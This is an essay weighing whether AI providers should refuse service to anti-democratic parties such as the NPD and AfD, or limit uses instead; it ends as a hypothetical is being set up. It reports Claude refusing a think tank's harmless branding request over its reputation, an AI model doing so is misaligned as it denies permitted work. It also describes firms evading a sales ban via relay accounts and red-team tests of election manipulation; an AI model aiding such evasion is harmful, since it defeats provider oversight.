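People who want to exclude anti-democrats often appeal to Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, from a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that if a tolerant society extends unlimited tolerance even to the intolerant, and is not prepared to defend itself, the intolerant will destroy it. People quote his conditions less often. He thought it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as rational argument could counter them and public opinion could keep them in check, but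 he claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because they might refuse to argue at all. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, which argues against the popular reading, quotes the passage at length.

The end of Popper's note on tolerance, reprinted in the blog post *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015), describes followers whose leaders forbid them to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols". Popper said that such movements place themselves outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder.

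On these terms, Popper would probably not have wanted the NPD suppressed in 2017, since voters, rival parties and local initiatives were already keeping it in check. But refusing service is much milder than suppression, so his conditions do not strictly apply to it. A supporter of refusal could also argue that a company turning the NPD away is part of the public opinion that keeps such a party in check. I think this is the best use of Popper here, but public opinion consists of many people making up their own minds, and the decision of a few executives is a poor substitute for it.

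### Complicity in a party's aims

The main moral argument for refusing is that a supplier who knowingly strengthens a party that would strip other people of equal rights shares responsibility for the result. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They treat carrying out a wrong together as more than complicity, because each participant is a principal, and pardoning a past wrong as less, because the pardon contributes nothing to it.

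A supplier does not have to join in. In the book itself, Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give the example of a householder who donates to a Boy Scout troop's project and so contributes to it without joining the troop. The contributor needs to know only that the principal is doing wrong and that the contribution helps. How much blame follows depends on four things, which Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, puts into a formula:

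blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew what they were doing. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has zero responsibility, so both terms are zero. Badness is how wrong the principal's act is. Contribution is how much the help matters, and shared purpose is how far the contributor shares the principal's goals.

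A provider that sells to every party shares no purpose with the NPD, so the second term is zero, but the first can still be large. The provider sells voluntarily, and after the 2017 judgment it can hardly claim not to know the NPD's aims, though it could more plausibly claim this about a party on which no court has ruled. Taking away the rights of a large part of the population would be a very grave wrong. The party may never get the chance to commit it, but the definition includes contributions that are only potentially causal. The party's campaigning is legal, but that does not help the provider, since people can have a legal right to do something morally wrong.

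Most of the dispute is therefore about contribution. One of the main components of contribution is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose, for illustration, that a party has a 10% chance of achieving its aims, and that one provider's model is essential in ways that account for 2 of those 10 percentage points. The provider's centrality is then one fifth. If the party could switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one in all those cases, the provider's centrality would be zero.

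The most serious objection to the complicity argument is that general-purpose models are often replaceable. First, centrality is only one component of contribution. It also matters how direct the help is and how easily it can be reversed, so a replaceable supplier may be less to blame but still share some blame. Second, a replaceable supplier can still change some details of the outcome. Lepora and Goodin discuss bomber pilots who together cause a firestorm, and point out that one pilot's bombs usually kill some people who would have survived the others' bombs. Similarly, a party that moved to a weaker model might run a somewhat worse campaign. Replaceability also depends on what other providers do. If all but one refuse, the last becomes much more central.

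The complicity argument is harder to apply to general services. The provider's engineers contribute directly when they spend weeks fitting a model to a party's voter files. The provider contributes much less when the party's software sends the model text to translate, and hardly at all when the treasurer uses a chat account to add up membership fees, which is about as much help as the electricity company gives. The argument therefore supports refusing a custom deployment far better than it supports closing every account. Even for a custom deployment, the blame is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against selling but other reasons, such as the value of treating parties equally, can outweigh it.

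### What the NPD lacked

When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the NPD in 2017, it cited the party's weak organisation, limited ability to campaign and marginal reach, and saw no sign that public relations work could make up for these weaknesses. AI might help a party overcome them. In 2017 a party needed people to write its leaflets, answer its letters, edit its videos and keep its branches running. A party with few volunteers can now give much of that work to a model.

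If AI supplied what a hostile but harmless party lacked, it could make that party dangerous. Refusing service would help keep the party below the threshold for a ban. Supporters can present this as the gentler course, since the state would not have to dissolve the party, which is its harshest measure, and the country would avoid a divisive trial.

Where courts can ban anti-democratic parties, companies are not the last line of defence, which somewhat weakens the case for refusing service. In the second NPD case, the judges found only that indications of success were lacking at the time, which leaves room for a new application if the party grows. But that case took three years, and a party can grow a good deal in that time. By then a ban may also do more harm, because more people will resent it.

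It is less clear that AI could supply everything the NPD lacked. It could help most easily with writing and administration, but the party's reach was marginal because people avoided it, as most of the Schneeberg marchers did. A model could produce more leaflets without changing that, unless the party used it to hide who was behind them, and a provider can forbid all customers from doing that. The NPD's rivals can buy the same models, so the party would gain on them only if AI helps small, disorganised parties more than large ones. That is plausible, since large parties already have staff, but confirming it would take evidence about campaigns.

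The argument also works much better for a party like the NPD, which has hostile aims and few resources, than for the AfD, which already has the organisation, money and reach that the NPD lacked. Denying AI tools to the AfD would not keep it small. Olsen, by contrast, is concerned with parties that are no longer marginal, and allows stronger measures as they come closer to government. Someone who wants providers to refuse both parties will need a different argument for each.

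The claim that refusal is mild is also in tension with the claim that it works. If AI could lift a failing party over the threshold, a party without it is at a serious disadvantage in elections, and refusal begins to look like the restriction of rights that Müller warns against. If AI makes little difference, refusal is harmless to the party but achieves little. AI may matter enough for refusal to work without mattering so much that refusal amounts to exclusion from politics, but supporters have to show this.

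### Freedom of association and conscience

Another argument for refusal is based on the interests of the people who would do the work, whatever effect refusing has. An engineer from an immigrant family may reasonably object to spending a month building tools for a party that would take away her vote. Olsen bases his list of permitted measures on rights like the right to refuse such work, which protect people's interest in living on their own terms and which people may also use strategically.

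Conscience gives a company only a limited reason to refuse service. It belongs to individuals, so a company can respect an employee's objection by giving the work to someone else. Conscience matters most for custom deployments, where employees work directly for the customer, and little for standard accounts, which no employee needs to handle. If so many engineers object that the company cannot staff a project, it has a good practical reason to turn the project down, but not to close the party's other accounts.

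The company's own freedom of association would cover every product, but it is weaker than a person's because a provider sells to almost anyone with a payment card, unlike a club that chooses its members. Theil argues in *Private Censorship and Structural Dominance* that private platforms generally open to the public should have obligations to their users under freedom of expression. He is writing about social media, but a similar argument could apply to the few companies that supply the best AI models. Olsen himself considers the objection that coordinated use of private rights can greatly reduce the real freedom of its targets. He replies that democracies are not ideal, and that citizens may compensate when some participants do not accept equal rights. That reply is easier to accept for a scattered boycott than for three companies acting together.

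Freedom of association also cannot show that providers *should* refuse, because it equally allows them to serve the party, and a new owner can reverse the policy. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, PayPal was among the first companies to remove far-right users, and Elon Musk let white nationalists back onto Twitter after he bought it. For David Renton, the central weakness of such removals is that they rely on huge private businesses with undemocratic structures, which until 2019 had treated the far right as a commercial opportunity. Anyone who wants dependable protection for democracy has reason to be wary of a method that works only as long as the owners agree.

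### A precedent: Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already excludes some customers because of who they are, and gives the defence of democracy as a reason. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended a ban on use in certain countries, including China, to organisations controlled from those countries, wherever the organisations operate. The rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported it as the first such limit by an American AI company.

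Anthropic said it was concerned that authoritarian states can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people in those companies want. It also feared that such customers would use its models to train competing ones, and it tied the rule to a commitment that powerful AI should "advance democratic interests". Under the rule, a subsidiary in Singapore that wants help with its invoices loses access even though nobody accuses it of misuse. A provider with such a rule cannot say that it never judges customers by identity, so it needs another reason to serve an anti-democratic party.

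There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Anthropic's test concerns ownership, which is a matter of record, even if complicated company structures can obscure it. A party has no owner, so a provider would have to judge the party's intentions. The rule also rests on foreign legal compulsion, so the subsidiary's own opinions are irrelevant, whereas a provider would refuse a party precisely because of its opinions and plans. A Chinese-owned company does not stand for election where it buys software, but excluding a domestic party affects a contest in which the provider's other customers may be competing.

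The precedent therefore strongly supports the view that a company may put the defence of democracy above a sale without waiting for the individual customer to do something wrong, but it offers no method for identifying an anti-democratic party. It also suggests that enforcement takes a lot of work. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Chinese firms have got round the rule by using services that relay their requests through overseas accounts, and Anthropic has looked for signs such as the time zone of a user's computer.

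### Deciding what counts as anti-democratic

All these arguments assume that someone can tell which parties are anti-democratic, but theorists disagree about the definition. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* compares two influential ones. Bastiaan Rijpkema defines democracy as the ability to revise past decisions, and thinks intervention is justified when a party threatens that ability in fundamental ways. Alexander Kirshner starts from the right of everyone, including anti-democrats, to take part in politics, and would consider intervention once someone interferes with others' participation.

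These tests can give different verdicts on the same party. A party might propose to close the country's mosques and deny welfare benefits to Muslims, but leave elections, opposition parties and the press alone. Under the German definition, its programme attacks human dignity. Rijpkema's test would probably not justify intervention, because voters could still reverse these policies, and under Kirshner's the programme alone would not be enough. A provider that refused this party would be taking a side in a dispute among people who all want to defend democracy.

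Supporters of refusal can reply that hard cases do not make every case hard. A court established the NPD's aims after a full trial. For parties that no court has examined, Olsen suggests warning signs:

- weak commitment to democratic rules, or denial that opponents are legitimate
- tolerance of violence, or readiness to curtail the liberties of opponents and the media
- a party's own claim to descend from a criminal regime
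- a record of undermining democracy in office, or admiration for foreign parties that have done so

These signs are useful evidence, but people still have to interpret them, and most parties' opponents could find a speech to fit the first.

Müller (2022), in *Citizens as Militant Democrats*, accepts that citizens may help to defend democracy, provided they separate its essentials from questions on which people can reasonably disagree. He thinks citizens' assemblies could help to draw that line. Badano and Nuti (2024), in *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, also look outside the central state, assigning the task of containing anti-democratic views to citizens, party activists and municipalities. Reviewing their book, Vallier (2025) warns that people who take on this task can treat reasonable objections as unreasonable and deepen the distrust that populists exploit. He believes this happened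 during the pandemic, when officials and citizens silenced legitimate doubts about lockdowns. The comparison is loose, since a company that turns away a customer silences nobody. But a party that claims powerful elites are against it could cite a letter from an American technology company closing its account as evidence.

Müller's earlier work contains the most practical response to the risk of misjudgement. He argues that when a state takes militant measures against individuals, it should respond to a pattern of behaviour rather than beliefs, restrict as little as possible and set a time limit, because democracy assumes that people can change their minds. A provider could adopt the same limits. It could decline to build custom tools for a party while leaving members' personal accounts alone, state which conduct led to the decision, and review the decision after a fixed period.

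## The case for serving every lawful party on equal terms

A provider that adopted all of Müller's limits would still be deciding for itself which parties are anti-democratic. People who want providers to serve every lawful party object to that. They can accept that the NPD's aims were vile and that other parties may be dangerous, but they think a company is the wrong judge. They think a provider should sell to a party on the same terms as to its rivals until a court bans it.

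### Extending the party privilege

The Basic Law leaves party bans to judges because the politicians who can apply for one are mostly the party's competitors. Executives at frontier providers don't stand for election, but they have their own reasons to misjudge a party. The party may have promised to tax their company or break it up. A government that dislikes the party may be a large customer, or may already be pressuring the company, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* described in 2025. Executives can also be too lenient, since a party that leads the polls may soon regulate their industry.

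Supporters of equal service argue that the caution behind the party privilege should apply to anyone who can do a party comparable harm, including a company that sells something parties need and can't easily get elsewhere.

The duty is moral, not legal, since the party privilege binds only public authorities. In *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output*, republished on the site Jotup, the think tank The Future of Free Speech similarly argues that AI companies are so influential that they should adopt a culture of free speech even where no law requires it. The think tank criticizes chatbots that refuse to write controversial things, so applying its argument to companies that refuse customers takes a further step.

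This case is weakest on whether parties need these models. *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, counted 883 posts with AI-generated content from German far-right accounts since April 2023. It called AI a "powerful complement" to the far right's existing strategies and not a "silver bullet". On that evidence, a party could have managed without AI in early 2025. But the study looked at published posts, and models have since become much better at the coding and office work that parties also have to do. If parties come to depend more on these models, providers will have a stronger duty to serve them on equal terms.

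### What Kelsen and Kirshner add

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen published his defence of democracy, *Verteidigung der Demokratie*, in 1932, a few months before the Nazis took power. According to *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026), he called democracy the form of government that defends itself least, but still concluded that it must grant a movement bent on destroying it "the same development opportunity as to any other conviction". He argued that a democracy that resisted the majority, perhaps by force, "has stopped being a democracy". He still held this view after 1945, although the Nazis had persecuted him for his Jewish origins.

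He reasoned that nobody can prove one set of political values correct, so the state should give everyone's political will equal weight. In his view, the majority must therefore decide and should compromise with the minority, and every political position must have the chance to compete openly for popular support.

The argument from open competition applies more to a company than the argument from majority rule, which barely applies at all. A company does not overrule the voters when it turns away a customer, but a provider that serves every party except one does change the contest between them, even though it is not the state. Kelsen's doubt about political truth also applies, since executives have no better access to it than voters do.

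Supporters of equal service don't have to accept the rest of Kelsen's theory. He opposed all restrictions on political competition, but they can accept that a court may ban a party and that providers should then stop serving it. They would also do better not to share his optimism about compromise. Baume and Ragazzoni object that a majority has little incentive to compromise with a minority that can never win power, for instance because of its religion or language. Such minorities often have the most to lose from an anti-democratic party.

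Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, two of Kelsen's few present-day followers, argue that any line between friends and enemies of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that whoever draws it can use it to exclude mere rivals. This argument fits companies better. Baume and Ragazzoni reply that a democracy can draw such lines through its own procedures, and cite the Swiss referendum of February 2020, in which voters extended the country's anti-racism law to cover sexual orientation. This may answer the objection when a state draws the line, but not when a provider does, because nobody votes on its terms of service.

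The political scientist Alexander Kirshner allows more exceptions than Kelsen. His *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) sets out principles for deciding when a democracy may deny someone the right to participate. In his view, people have that right because they have morally relevant interests at stake in political decisions, as Liberal Currents' *Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy* explains. People who hold anti-democratic opinions still pay taxes, obey the laws and send their children to school, so they keep the right. They can lose it by interfering with other people's rights or, according to Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013), by endangering representative government.

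Kirshner approves of how Britain's equality regulator dealt with the far-right British National Party, which refused to admit non-white members. The regulator took legal action, reasoning that non-white constituents could not rely on such a party to represent them. It made the party change its membership rule, but the party could still contest elections. A provider that followed this example would respond to the particular way a party interferes with others and would not cut it off entirely.

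Kirshner writes about rights against the state, so his argument, like Müller's objection to vigilantes, applies to AI providers only if parties cannot do without a frontier model.

### The party's voters

If a provider refuses to serve a party, it also harms the party's voters. They still have one vote each, but the people they elected answer letters more slowly, analyse bills with less help and campaign with poorer tools. Many of these voters may have chosen the party because of rents or wages, without wanting to abolish democratic institutions.

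*Antidemocratic Participation Revisited* (2020), which opens a Cato Unbound debate on the subject, summarizes the equality argument in Brian Kogelmann's reply. If a democracy lets anti-democrats participate, they may win and take away other people's votes, but restricting them creates a new political inequality. Kogelmann prefers the risk of letting them participate.

Losing the vote is much worse than having a party with inferior software, so a critic can accept the smaller, certain harm to prevent the larger one. Whether that is justified depends on how much refusal lowers the party's chance of success. Suppose a party has a 10% chance of taking the vote away from a tenth of the population, and refusal would cut that to 9.9%. The party's voters would then bear the burden of inferior software for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, whether or not refusal ever made a difference.

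### When the leading providers all refuse

One company's refusal is only an inconvenience to a party if competitors will still serve it, but a few companies refusing together could disable its AI tools. A company belonging to the AfD's federal executive built Alternita, which produces posts, slogans and graphics in the party's design. Correctiv's *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD* reports that the tool runs on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If all three refused service, Alternita would lose everything that Correctiv lists as its technical base.

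All three providers could refuse the same party without coordinating. Suppose each had a 30% chance of refusing a given party. If they decided independently, all three would refuse in about 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). But they follow the same news, worry about the same bad press and can consult the same official classifications. If they always made the same decision, all three would refuse in 30% of cases, and each could still assume that the party was free to use another provider.

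German companies experienced this dependence in June 2026, when the US government blocked an AI system for people who were not US citizens. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the industry association Bitkom, responded by calling for digital sovereignty to be a top political priority, according to Rundschau Online's *USA blockieren Top-KI* (2026). That block applied equally to all German parties, whereas joint refusals by the providers would deny one party the best tools while its competitors kept them.

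Refusing a party service may not cut it off completely, because it can run a model on its own machines. Its parliamentary groups may also be separate customers, as the AfD's group in Thuringia is. That group plans an AI server of its own and wants to use AI more intensively, according to n-tv's *Debatte um Datensicherheit* (2026). A local model would be useful to the group, though not necessarily as good as what its rivals have.

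The companies' products, and perhaps the companies themselves, also differ in their politics. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher had five chatbots answer as economists at an independent research institute and assess four possible German governments. Only SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's xAI, recommended the AfD. A chatbot's advice does not show whom its maker would accept as a customer, but this difference makes it less likely that providers would all refuse the same parties. If providers chose parties by their politics, each party would come to depend on a supplier that favoured it, which supporters of equal service would not consider an improvement.

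### What equal terms require

Serving parties on equal terms means the same price, the same rules and the same enforcement, with no discounts or special help for anyone.

Equal prices are easy to check, but a provider can charge every party the listed rate and still favour one with free credits, early access to a new model or a few weeks of an engineer's time. The simplest remedy is to give no party any of these. This would also spare engineers any conflict of conscience, because nobody at the company would be building tools for any party.

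Enforcement is harder to keep equal. Ellerton (2026), in *Investigation*, recounts that when Correctiv's reporters tested Alternita, it wrote a post warning of a "rainbow dictatorship", with a picture of a burning rainbow flag, and accepted material from a neo-Nazi publication without an error message. If output like this breaks a provider's rules, the provider should act against the AfD, even if the party then complains of bias. But it should also test the other parties' tools in the same way, without waiting for journalists to investigate them. A party that breaks the rules more often will receive more penalties, which is consistent with equal terms.

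The provider also has to check how its model responds to different customers. In Blaze Media (2026), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes mainstream climate science, says that Claude declined to help a colleague brand a conference website and gave the institute's reputation for climate change denial as its reason. Kendal is an interested party describing a single exchange. Still, a party whose harmless requests are refused because of its name gets worse service than its rivals, even if its account stays open.

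### A party that takes office

Refusing to serve a party is hardest in practice when that party wins power. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD has nominated Ulrich Siegmund for premier, according to MOZ's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). If he were elected, a provider that refused to serve the AfD would have to decide whether to serve the state government.

If a party it had refused won office, a provider could keep refusing the party while serving the ministries it ran. But the party would then gain access to the models just as it gained control of the police and the schools, after being denied them when it could only campaign. Ministers could also use an official account to draft speeches for party rallies. German law forbids governments to campaign with public resources, but a provider can't tell from a request for a speech where the minister will give it.

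The provider could refuse the state administration too, but then schools and tax offices would lose the service along with the party. If the party governed in a coalition, the provider would also refuse ministries that other parties ran.

A provider committed to equal terms would treat the state as the customer, whichever party governed. It would honour the contract the previous government signed, keep the governing party's own account separate and prohibit party work on official accounts. If a ministry asked for a list of the government's critics and their home addresses, the provider would refuse, as it would refuse any other ministry.

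This would not stop a government from using AI for ordinary paperwork with bad ends, such as drafting a decree that replaces independent officials with loyal ones. Supporters of equal service have to leave that to the courts, the voters and, in Germany, the federal government.

Supporters also have to assume that the courts are still independent. Once a government controls the judges, it can have its rivals banned, and a provider that serves only lawful parties will then serve only the government and its allies. The policy therefore needs an exception for such countries. Someone at the company will have to judge when it applies, and supporters wanted to keep companies out of such judgments. At least there is usually more public evidence about whether a government obeys its courts than about what an opposition party would do in power.

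### Unequal aims and the right to choose customers

Critics reply that equal terms aren't neutral when one party wants to use the model to take rights away from another party's voters. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra makes a similar point about elections. As Mila Ghorayeb reports in Cato Unbound, López-Guerra thinks that letting anti-democrats run for office disrespects the people they want to exclude, because it suggests that their community may not stand by them. Ghorayeb gives the example of Meir Kahane's party Kach, which called for the forcible removal of Palestinians and which Israel eventually banned. As long as Kach could run, Palestinian citizens of Israel voted knowing that others could vote for their expulsion.

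Equal terms can have unequal effects, since a model may help a party with few staff more than one with hundreds. Refusal has unequal effects too, and supporters of equal service claim only that a provider should not base its decisions on a party's aims. López-Guerra's complaint is also about the authorities that let the party onto the ballot, which a company selling it software did not do. Refusing some parties can make the problem worse, because the provider's service to the others then looks like approval.

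Some theorists accept part of the critics' case but still hesitate to restrict anti-democratic parties. Feisel, who develops a "reflexive" theory of democratic self-defence, accepts that outright anti-democrats have no claim to political tolerance, but argues that restricting them still has democratic costs and so should not be the first resort. Ghorayeb thinks a democracy can exclude such candidates without contradicting itself, but doubts that this is the most effective way to stop them.

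The other common objection is that suppliers choose their customers all the time. Printers, hall owners and advertising agencies turn parties away, and few people think democracy suffers. Kendal answers by asking readers to imagine power companies that decided which newspapers and churches could connect to the grid.

AI providers fall somewhere between printers and power companies. A household can usually connect to only one local grid, and the power company contributes nothing to what its customers write. A frontier model does write the text, so its provider has a better claim to object than a power company does. But a party that loses its printer can find another just as good, while only a few companies sell the best models.

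The objection therefore holds for custom work, which a provider could decline for all parties and still treat them equally. It is weaker for standard access, and how much weaker depends on the other providers. While several of them still sell to the party, one refusal does it little harm, and calling that exclusion would be an exaggeration. Supporters of equal service can still ask the first provider not to refuse, because it can't know how many others will follow.

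## The case for limiting uses and not customers

A provider can accept any lawful party as a customer and still bar all its customers from certain uses, such as impersonating voters or sabotaging an election count. OpenAI and Anthropic largely take this approach. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts how people use its products but does not exclude any line of business as such.

### What a provider can see

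A provider usually knows more about what a customer does with its model than about the customer's long-term aims. Germany's constitutional court needed three years and a full trial to determine the aims of the NPD. A provider can refuse a request for five hundred letters from invented pensioners without such an inquiry, because the deception is evident from the request.

Rules about uses can also apply to customers whose names the provider never learns. Anthropic's rules apply to the end users of products that other companies build on its model, Claude. If a party runs fake accounts through a campaign agency's software, Anthropic can act against the agency without knowing who the client is.

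A list of banned parties would also miss many of those who cause harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Refusing service to the NPD and the AfD would not have stopped any of them.

Companies also have a more selfish motive. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife gave money for election infrastructure in 2020, a politically neutral donation, and that Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail. A company that turned away a party by name could face worse. A rule that applies to everyone is easier to defend, though a party that breaks it will still complain.

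Legislators can also turn limits on use into law, whereas Congress could hardly ban particular parties from buying software. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* backs a US Senate bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates.

### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and attempts to demobilise voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning narrowly, as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

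Campaigns may therefore use OpenAI's models to write staff memos, plan events, summarise polls, secure their computers, write code, comply with regulations and analyse data for budgets or policy. Candidates can also get help with speeches, and their teams can try out slogans, as long as a person delivers them.

OpenAI forbids everyone, including people with no official link to a campaign, to do the following:

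- produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or personalised advertisements at scale, or automate sending them
- work out which voter or donor should receive which message
- run a public chatbot that talks to voters, supporters or journalists for a campaign
- connect campaign text to outside distribution tools

The rule on tailored messages applies to a campaign even if a human checks each one before it goes out. OpenAI has taken roughly this approach for years. A post on its user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here".

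OpenAI says that these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That reason has nothing to do with any party's aims. It also suggests that the limits are temporary, but OpenAI gives no date or condition for lifting them, and the reason will weaken with each election. The limits also don't distinguish honest messages from dishonest ones. They ban a truthful, clearly labelled email asking members to vote for a candidate if a model writes thousands of versions of it.

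### Anthropic's retreat from a general ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, was much stricter. It barred users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, from soliciting votes or donations, and from lobbying officials. Read literally, it prevented a residents' group from using Claude to write a leaflet supporting a cycle lane.

According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the company had imposed this ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users had told Anthropic that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

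The ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" lasted fourteen months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old text with the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections, and found that the new version no longer included the ban. The new version has a longer section on deception, which covers fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsors, and networks of sites falsely presented as independent of one another.

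Several election rules remain. Users may not send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin, fabricate statements by candidates, spread false information about voting, disrupt the counting or certification of votes, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from the polls.

The two companies now disagree about what makes AI campaigning dangerous. OpenAI restricts the volume and tailoring of campaign messages, even if every word is true. Anthropic mainly restricts lying, and leaves tailoring to privacy law and its own privacy rules. OpenAI's view has some merit, because a party that sends each voter a private message can promise opposite things to different people without anyone seeing all the messages. But parties have long sent different letters to farmers and to students. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI makes such messages much more persuasive.

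### The tests of April 2026

Rules about uses work only if the model and the company can tell a forbidden request from a permitted one. Anthropic published its most detailed evidence on this in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The company gave two models 600 prompts modelled on the way people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic education. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases, getting about one prompt wrong.

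The paired design is useful because it penalises both refusing too much and complying too much. A model that refused everything would score 50%, and so would one that never refused.

A second test simulated influence operations, in which someone tries to sway opinion with fake people and fabricated content. Its multi-turn conversations copied the step-by-step approach a manipulator might take. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. But a manipulator can try more than once. If each inappropriate response gave the manipulator what they wanted and attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 27% of the time with Opus and 41% with Sonnet. Anthropic adds monitoring after release, which should catch some of these attempts.

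In a third test, models had to plan and run an entire campaign without human prompting. Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. Without them, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. The protection therefore came mostly from the safeguards, not from a lack of ability, and a party that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can choose one without safeguards.

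The 600-prompt test measured how well Claude follows Anthropic's rules, not whether those rules protect elections. The rules have since changed. In April, a request for messages aimed at individual voters broke them, but now it doesn't necessarily do so. The results also don't show whether Claude treats the same harmless request differently when it comes from a despised party rather than a popular one. Anthropic runs a separate test of political even-handedness, on which Opus scored 95% and Sonnet 96%, but it varies the opinions in the prompt, not the customer sending it.

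Usage data suggest that few people break the election rules in the consumer app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and put violations at about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again described misuse as rare, although about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics. But a party's own software normally reaches the model through the API, as the AfD's Alternita does, so figures for the app reveal little about organised campaigns.

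### Where identity comes back in

Anthropic's policy also prohibits users from providing material support for organisations or individuals "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". Under this rule, help with a harmless task can be a violation if the wrong organisation receives it. For example, making a spreadsheet of membership fees may count as material support if the members belong to a terrorist group.

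The clause's reach depends on the phrases "associated with" and "hateful behavior", which Anthropic doesn't define in the policy. On a broad reading, it covers the NPD because of the party's aims. If it covers only groups that use or back violence, it probably doesn't apply to the NPD, since the German judges attributed little violence to the party. The broad reading would indirectly introduce refusal of service, with no published test for which parties it covers. The narrow reading is easier to defend because violence is conduct that the police and the courts can establish. OpenAI's policy bars people from using its services for terrorism and violence, including hate-based violence, and has no comparable clause about organisations.

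Identity also matters once a customer has broken the rules. Anthropic does not allow banned customers to return through another account, or others to give them access. A party could therefore lose all access because of what some of its people did, and the provider would have to decide whose acts count as the party's. If a volunteer in one local branch sets up fifty fake accounts, it would be harsh to cut off the parliamentary group. The German court's rules for attributing members' acts to a party would suit a provider quite well, but neither company's published policy contains similar rules. Anthropic's new text also lets it suspend or terminate access when it suspects a violation, whereas the old text required it to have learned of a violation.

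Anthropic also influences Claude's own behaviour by training it on a constitution, which says that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The January 2026 constitution also asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and clerks, who could refuse. If AI replaced them, that check would disappear, so Claude should think of itself as one of the many hands that such a project needs.

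To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gains it through a fair process or through fraud, coercion or evading constitutional limits. It should also consider whether that person acts openly and remains accountable to courts, elections and a free press. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of the few things Claude must never do, however good the argument for it seems.

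A party that campaigns openly and wins votes honestly does well on most of the test in Claude's constitution, even if its programme would put the courts under government control. The test becomes hard to pass only when someone begins to carry out that programme. The German court, by contrast, treats party bans as preventive. A provider that relies on Claude's constitution alone accepts that it will help such a party grow and then refuse to help it abuse its power.

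### The other providers

Rules about uses differ between companies, so a party refused by one can try another. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of eight developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found the policies broad, vague and poorly grounded in international human rights law. They also sent each company's model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral answered most openly, and xAI's Grok 4 ranked first overall for free speech, though no company scored excellent.

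All the models except the Chinese model DeepSeek complied more often with requests to set out an argument in the abstract than with requests to write a social media post making the same argument. Their responses thus tended to match OpenAI's distinction between helping someone think and producing material for circulation, whatever their companies' written policies allowed.

These results are more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently. But Meta released Llama 4 with open weights, so it has no account to close when someone running a copy breaks its rules. The same is true of any developer that publishes its weights. Limits on uses therefore work best at companies that keep their models on their own servers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best ones.

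### Five requests from one party

The invented party would disenfranchise naturalised citizens and put the courts under government control. In the version where it has 40% of the vote in one state, it is still lawful and has business accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

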